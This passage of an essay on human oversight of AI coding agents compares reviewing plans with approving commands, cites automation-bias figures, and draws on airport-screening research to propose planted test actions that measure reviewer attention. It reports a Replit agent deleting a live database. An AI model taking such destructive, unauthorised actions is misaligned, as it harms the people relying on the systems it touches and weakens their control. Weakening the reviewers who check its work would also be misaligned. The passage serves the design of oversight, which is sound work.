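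Reviewing only plans and irreversible actions can take less time than reading every approval prompt. A developer who read ten plans and checked five irreversible actions a day, at 6.4 minutes each, would spend 96 minutes, whereas reading 500 prompts quickly would take 4.2 hours. People also seem to engage more with plans than with commands.

Software can also enforce boundaries the same way every time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares a rule that lets an agent read only the project folder with a model that has to judge whether reading a system's list of user accounts is relevant to fixing a bug. Once someone has written the rule, applying it takes no judgement. The same paper argues that only people can supply some of the missing information, such as how much risk they will accept, so no automated reviewer can fully replace them. That seems right,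 but the paper's evidence from industry practice is out of date. In April 2026 it found no deployed system that trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but most Claude Code sessions now begin in auto mode.

Boundaries fail when they allow too much. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. The paper traces the incident to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. Withholding that access would certainly have prevented the deletion, while an approval prompt might have stopped it.

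Having people check plans instead of commands saves time, but the harder objection is that it doesn't make their check independent. Plans consist largely of judgment calls, and on judgment calls the 50 analysts followed the agent 86% of the time. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, much as a nurse might hear "4.8 mils" before looking at the order.

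Mitchell et al. and the trial's researchers both suggest asking people for their view before the agent gives its own. Nuclear sites use this method in concurrent verification. It should help, but maybe less than one would hope, because analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, as KIberblick reports. Some of those switches may have been good decisions. The trial's researchers also suggest that agents give the best case for each option, which might help more because the agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst would choose the other option.

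The two camps partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval and reviewing related changes as a batch. The camps still disagree about how far to rely on a person's attention. The available figures for command prompts support relying on it very little. There is no measured catch rate for plans and irreversible acts, so a company that moves its reviewers to these should check whether they catch any problems.

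### Rare targets and planted tests

Even if a person reviews only an agent's irreversible actions, nearly all of them will be fine. Airport security officers have the same problem, since almost no bag contains a bomb. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) varied how often the target appeared in a laboratory task loosely modelled on baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The targets were no harder to see, but volunteers who seldom found one gave up looking sooner.

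Trained officers show the effect too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new officers on simulated bags. The officers detected more threats when threats were common. A short block in which half the bags contained a threat and the officers got feedback on their answers also improved their performance on the next block, when threats were rare again.

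Airports use a related method during ordinary work. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the officer it was a test. This measures the officer's catch rate and makes threats a little less rare. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, called "canaries", in the output and responding to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining.

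Planted commands would be a good way to measure attention. With 500 prompts a day and one dangerous command in 1,000, a developer would see 100 dangerous commands in 200 working days, and most of the ones they approved would go undetected. Planting five commands a day would give 100 known cases in 20 days, enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points.

Planted commands would probably do less to sustain attention. Five of them would raise the dangerous share from 0.1% to 1.1%, about the level at which the laboratory volunteers missed 30%. Reaching the level at which they missed only 7% would take another 500 planted commands a day. A short burst of practice at the start of a session would be more practical. Twenty prompts, half of them dangerous and all with feedback, would take about ten minutes.

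If a developer sees only five irreversible acts a day, one planted act every other day would already make up one prompt in 11, but it would produce only ten results a month, too few to judge one person. A team of 20 would produce 200, enough to judge whether the safeguard works without ranking individuals. Pooling results this way also reduces a risk Mitchell and colleagues raise, that managers will use such data to police their staff.

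People miss some rare targets in searches because they respond too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often realised their mistake just after they had answered, and caught many of the missed targets if they could correct their last response. An agent could give people time to correct a mistaken approval by waiting ten seconds before doing anything irreversible.

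None of these ideas has been tested on approval prompts, and they may not work there. A gun is visible in an X-ray, but a command's danger may lie in a file that the prompt doesn't show. Anthropic's testers missed far more than 30% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous, so rarity can't fully explain the misses. The testers also had code to write, while a baggage officer's only job is to look. Repeated tests with feedback might keep developers alert for months, or might only teach them to recognise the tests.
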